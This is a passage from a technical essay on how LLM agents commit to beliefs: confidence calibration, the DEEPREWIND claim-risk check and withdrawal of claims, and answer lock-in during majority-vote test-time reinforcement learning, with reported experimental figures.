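If γ is 0.5 and the first chance is 58%, the agent should look up anything it is less than 29% sure of. The model's stated confidence was poorly calibrated, with an average error of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. A correction fitted to earlier answers reduced the error to 0.03, but the average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

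In another experiment, the agent wrote code to read data files whose format it could either test or guess. An agent trained only with reinforcement learning always ran a test before its first attempt, even when running the code carried a smaller penalty than testing. An agent trained with estimated probabilities in its prompt adjusted to the penalties and scored 0.268 instead of 0.259. Explicit estimates clearly changed when the agents committed, but on these more realistic tasks the better timing raised the score by only about 3.5%.

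### Withdrawing a commitment

Even a careful agent will sometimes accept a claim that later evidence contradicts. Restoring an earlier copy of its state may not be enough to recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, take a more selective approach for agents that search the web and write research reports. Their program keeps a graph of the agent's sources, claims, plans and draft passages, with links showing which depend on which. Before the agent accepts a claim, the program estimates three quantities between 0 and 1: how far the claim would narrow the remaining hypotheses, how much contrary evidence it would set aside, and how much work it would take to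 undo. It then calculates

risk = (average of the three) × (1 − chance that later research would expose an error),

and blocks the claim if the risk is above 0.35. Suppose the average is 0.6. If later research has a 50% chance of exposing an error, the risk is 0.30 and the agent may accept the claim. If that chance is only 20%, the risk is 0.48 and the agent has to look for more evidence or keep other hypotheses open. As with the exit cost of region B, a commitment needs less support when the agent can discover a mistake and undo it cheaply.

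If strong contrary evidence turns up later, the program withdraws the claim and marks the plans and drafts that depended on it as out of date, but keeps any finding that has independent support. Abaskohi and colleagues tested the two parts separately with GPT-4o. In the table, "findings recovered" is the share of the benchmark's important findings for a task that appeared in the agent's report.

| Version | Accepted claims that later evidence overturned | Findings recovered |
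|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| Withdrawal only | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| Check before accepting only | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Both | 13.1% | 19.6% |

Most of the benefit came from checking first. The middle column understates the value of withdrawal, since it counts an overturned claim even if the agent withdrew it promptly, but checking also did better in the last column. Three newer models, including GPT-5.4, also recovered more findings with the full program. The program made the agent harder to mislead as well. When the experimenters planted evidence against a claim at the start, the agent avoided an unsupported commitment in 76% of runs with the program and 38% without it.

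The share of overturned claims is an imperfect measure because an agent that stopped looking for evidence would score well. Abaskohi and colleagues also didn't check whether the risk estimates were accurate. The program can withdraw a claim only from the agent's notes and drafts, not from an email already sent.

### Lock-in during training

A commitment in an agent's context ends with the run, but training can build one into the model. In majority-vote test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on unlabeled questions. It answers each question several times and is rewarded for giving the most common answer. A leading answer therefore becomes more likely to lead next time, much like a technology with increasing returns in Arthur's model. The reward measures agreement rather than correctness, so more training adds no evidence about which answer is right.

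In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this process in three small models from 2024, with up to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 multiple-choice questions. A question counted as decided when one option reached a probability of 95%. In the question sets where training continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions were decided, and no other option later overtook the winner.

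The winner usually emerges long before that point, in an early contest between the two leading options that depends partly on which answers the model happens to sample. In the simplest version, where training on one option doesn't directly change the scores of the others, the runner-up's chance of winning is approximately

P(Z > g / (σ√η)).

Here Z is a standard normal random variable, g is the initial gap between the two options in log-odds, η is the size of each training step, and σ measures the noise in the votes. If the options start level, each wins half the time. If the gap equals σ√η, the option that starts behind wins 16% of the time. Cutting η to a quarter of its value halves σ√η, so with the same gap that chance falls to 2.3%.

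Smaller steps thus help keep the initial leader ahead, whether or not it is right. For one model, the leader was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions.

In a real network, a change to one option also affects the others, which can help the runner-up win. Hwang and colleagues measured these effects before training and used them to simulate each contest. In their main tests, the predictions had an average squared error of 0.12 to 0.16, which was 0.06 to 0.08 lower than the error of a statistical model fitted to the actual results. The method may not predict lock-in as well when a model writes long solutions, because the tests used single-letter answers and the method leaves out several features of ordinary training.

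The pattern also appears on written mathematics problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines problems on which Llama-3.2-3B ended up wrong. Early in training, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time, but in the final third it almost never did. Once an answer stops winning, the training no longer rewards it. The collapse was less severe in stronger models.

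An operator who has saved the original model can easily undo all this by going back to it, but nothing in the training shows that there is a reason to. The operator could find out by comparing the model's answers with a few known ones, or by predicting in advance which questions are still close calls and labelling those.

### What a second try changes

In most of these tests, an agent that has made a mistake can try again by repeating a search, choosing another route or rewriting a claim. According to theory, such an agent should keep comparing its options and never commit, unless switching or deliberating carries a penalty. The agents that ignored contrary evidence had it in time to change course, so their mistake differs from the one in the hub, where the agent learns too late that B is bad.

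These agents more closely resemble the successful participants in *Confidence Freeze*, who responded less to losses even though switching was easy. Organizational lock-in is also not a close match, because the agents had no old equipment or hard-won skills to give up. Using existing evidence better is likely to help such agents more than searching longer for new evidence.

The results fit the theory better where the experimenters set the penalties. In Pandora's box, naming a box ends the task, and a model given the probabilities came close to the best possible reward. In the building without a map, long plans helped when information was good and failures did little harm, as option value would suggest. But Huang and colleagues told their agents to be cautious or aggressive, so their results show which policy does better but not whether an agent would choose it.

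A more direct test would put an agent in the hub in two versions of the task, with the same signals about B in each. The agent could leave B freely in one version but not in the other. If it gathered the same amount of evidence in both, it would be ignoring whether it could leave B.
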